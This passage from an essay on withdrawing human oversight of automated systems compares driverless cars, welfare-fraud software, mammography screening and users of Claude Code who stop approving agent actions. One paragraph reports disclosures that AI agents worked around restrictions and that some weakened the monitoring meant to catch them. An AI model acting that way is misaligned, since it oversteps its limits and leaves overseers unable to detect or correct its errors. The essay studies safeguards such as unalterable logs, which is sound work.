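Fear of driverless cars rose by ten points around the time an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had a safety driver, who wasn't watching the road, and the visible presence of a human doesn't seem to have protected the public's trust. Fear was still high a year later but had fallen by 2022, which suggests that this kind of distrust can last a year or more without being permanent.

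Cruise's crash had no visible effect on the national figure, which was two points lower in early 2024 than a year before. The largest rise came before the crash, between 2022 and 2023. Attitudes in San Francisco may have changed more, but few of the people AAA surveyed had ever encountered a driverless taxi. In 2025 only 13% said they would trust one, up from 9% in 2024, though Waymo's record had improved much faster.

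### Software agents

Users of AI agents that write software often withdraw oversight themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do it in more than 40%, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

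Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users are watching more closely, because someone who approves every action can refuse one instead of interrupting.

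Anthropic describes the change as gradual and says this suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It also says the change may just reflect users adjusting the default setting to suit themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that the product was improving at the same time. Cautious users may also leave before they reach 750 sessions, which would raise the average even if nobody who stays changes their habits.

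The data measure reliance, but they don't show whether users who stopped approving actions ended up with more faulty code, or whether they approved actions one by one when a mistake would have been serious. A programmer can often undo a bad change, which makes it reasonable to check less. But deleting a database or emailing a customer may be impossible to undo, and a single approval setting can apply to every action in a session.

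In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken actions nobody intended, sometimes by working around restrictions. Some of OpenAI's agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. This is a serious problem for any plan that withdraws review after a run of good results, because such a plan relies on the software's errors leaving a trace reviewers can find. Logs that the agent can't alter would help, as would requiring a person to approve a few kinds of action however good the agent's record is.

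The disclosures don't cover how users reacted. A company could check whether people with hundreds of sessions went back to approving actions one by one that month, which would be a rare chance to observe operators restoring their own oversight.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What people stopped doing | Evidence beforehand | What happened to errors | Evidence about trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
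| Michigan | Deciding who had committed fraud | State counted errors only afterwards | 93% of rechecked automated findings were wrong | Lawsuits |
| Robodebt | Investigating before raising a debt | Pilot, but no lawful basis for averaging | A$721 million to refund | Testimony to public inquiries |
| Swedish mammography | Second reading for most women | Randomised trial alongside full review | More cancers found, no more false alarms | Women didn't know their group |
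| Utah renewals | Nothing in the first phase | Doctors check every renewal | 13 safety concerns by September | Board asked for suspension |
| Waymo | Sitting behind the wheel | Years of supervised driving | Fewer serious crashes than human drivers | National surveys, not specific to Waymo |
| Cruise | Sitting behind the wheel | Supervised driving and staged permits | One crash led to suspension | Regulators withdrew permits |
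| Claude Code | Approving each action | Each user's own experience | Not reported | More sessions run without approval |

The gradual cases mostly turned out better, but they also differed from the sudden ones in other ways, so we can't conclude that pace was the reason. Michigan and Australia were accusing people of owing money, while Sweden was offering a health check. Utah's patients chose to use the software and can go back to a doctor, and a taxi passenger can call another car, but a welfare recipient can't opt out. Organisations that plan careful stages may also be the ones that test their software properly, publish their results and respond to complaints, all of which could protect trust by themselves.

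The cases also do not divide neatly into staged and sudden withdrawal. Robodebt had a pilot, and Cruise earned its permits in steps. The Swedish trial changed how mammograms were read for about 53,000 women without phasing the change in, but its control group let researchers see whether the change was doing harm.

The pace of withdrawal matters most when the software is much worse than its owners think. Michigan could have learned from its first few hundred findings that most were false, before it accused thousands of people. In Swedish mammography, switching suddenly to the same software would probably have caught just as many cancers, but the health service would have had no comparison group. If the software had been bad, the service might have taken years to discover that it was missing cancers.
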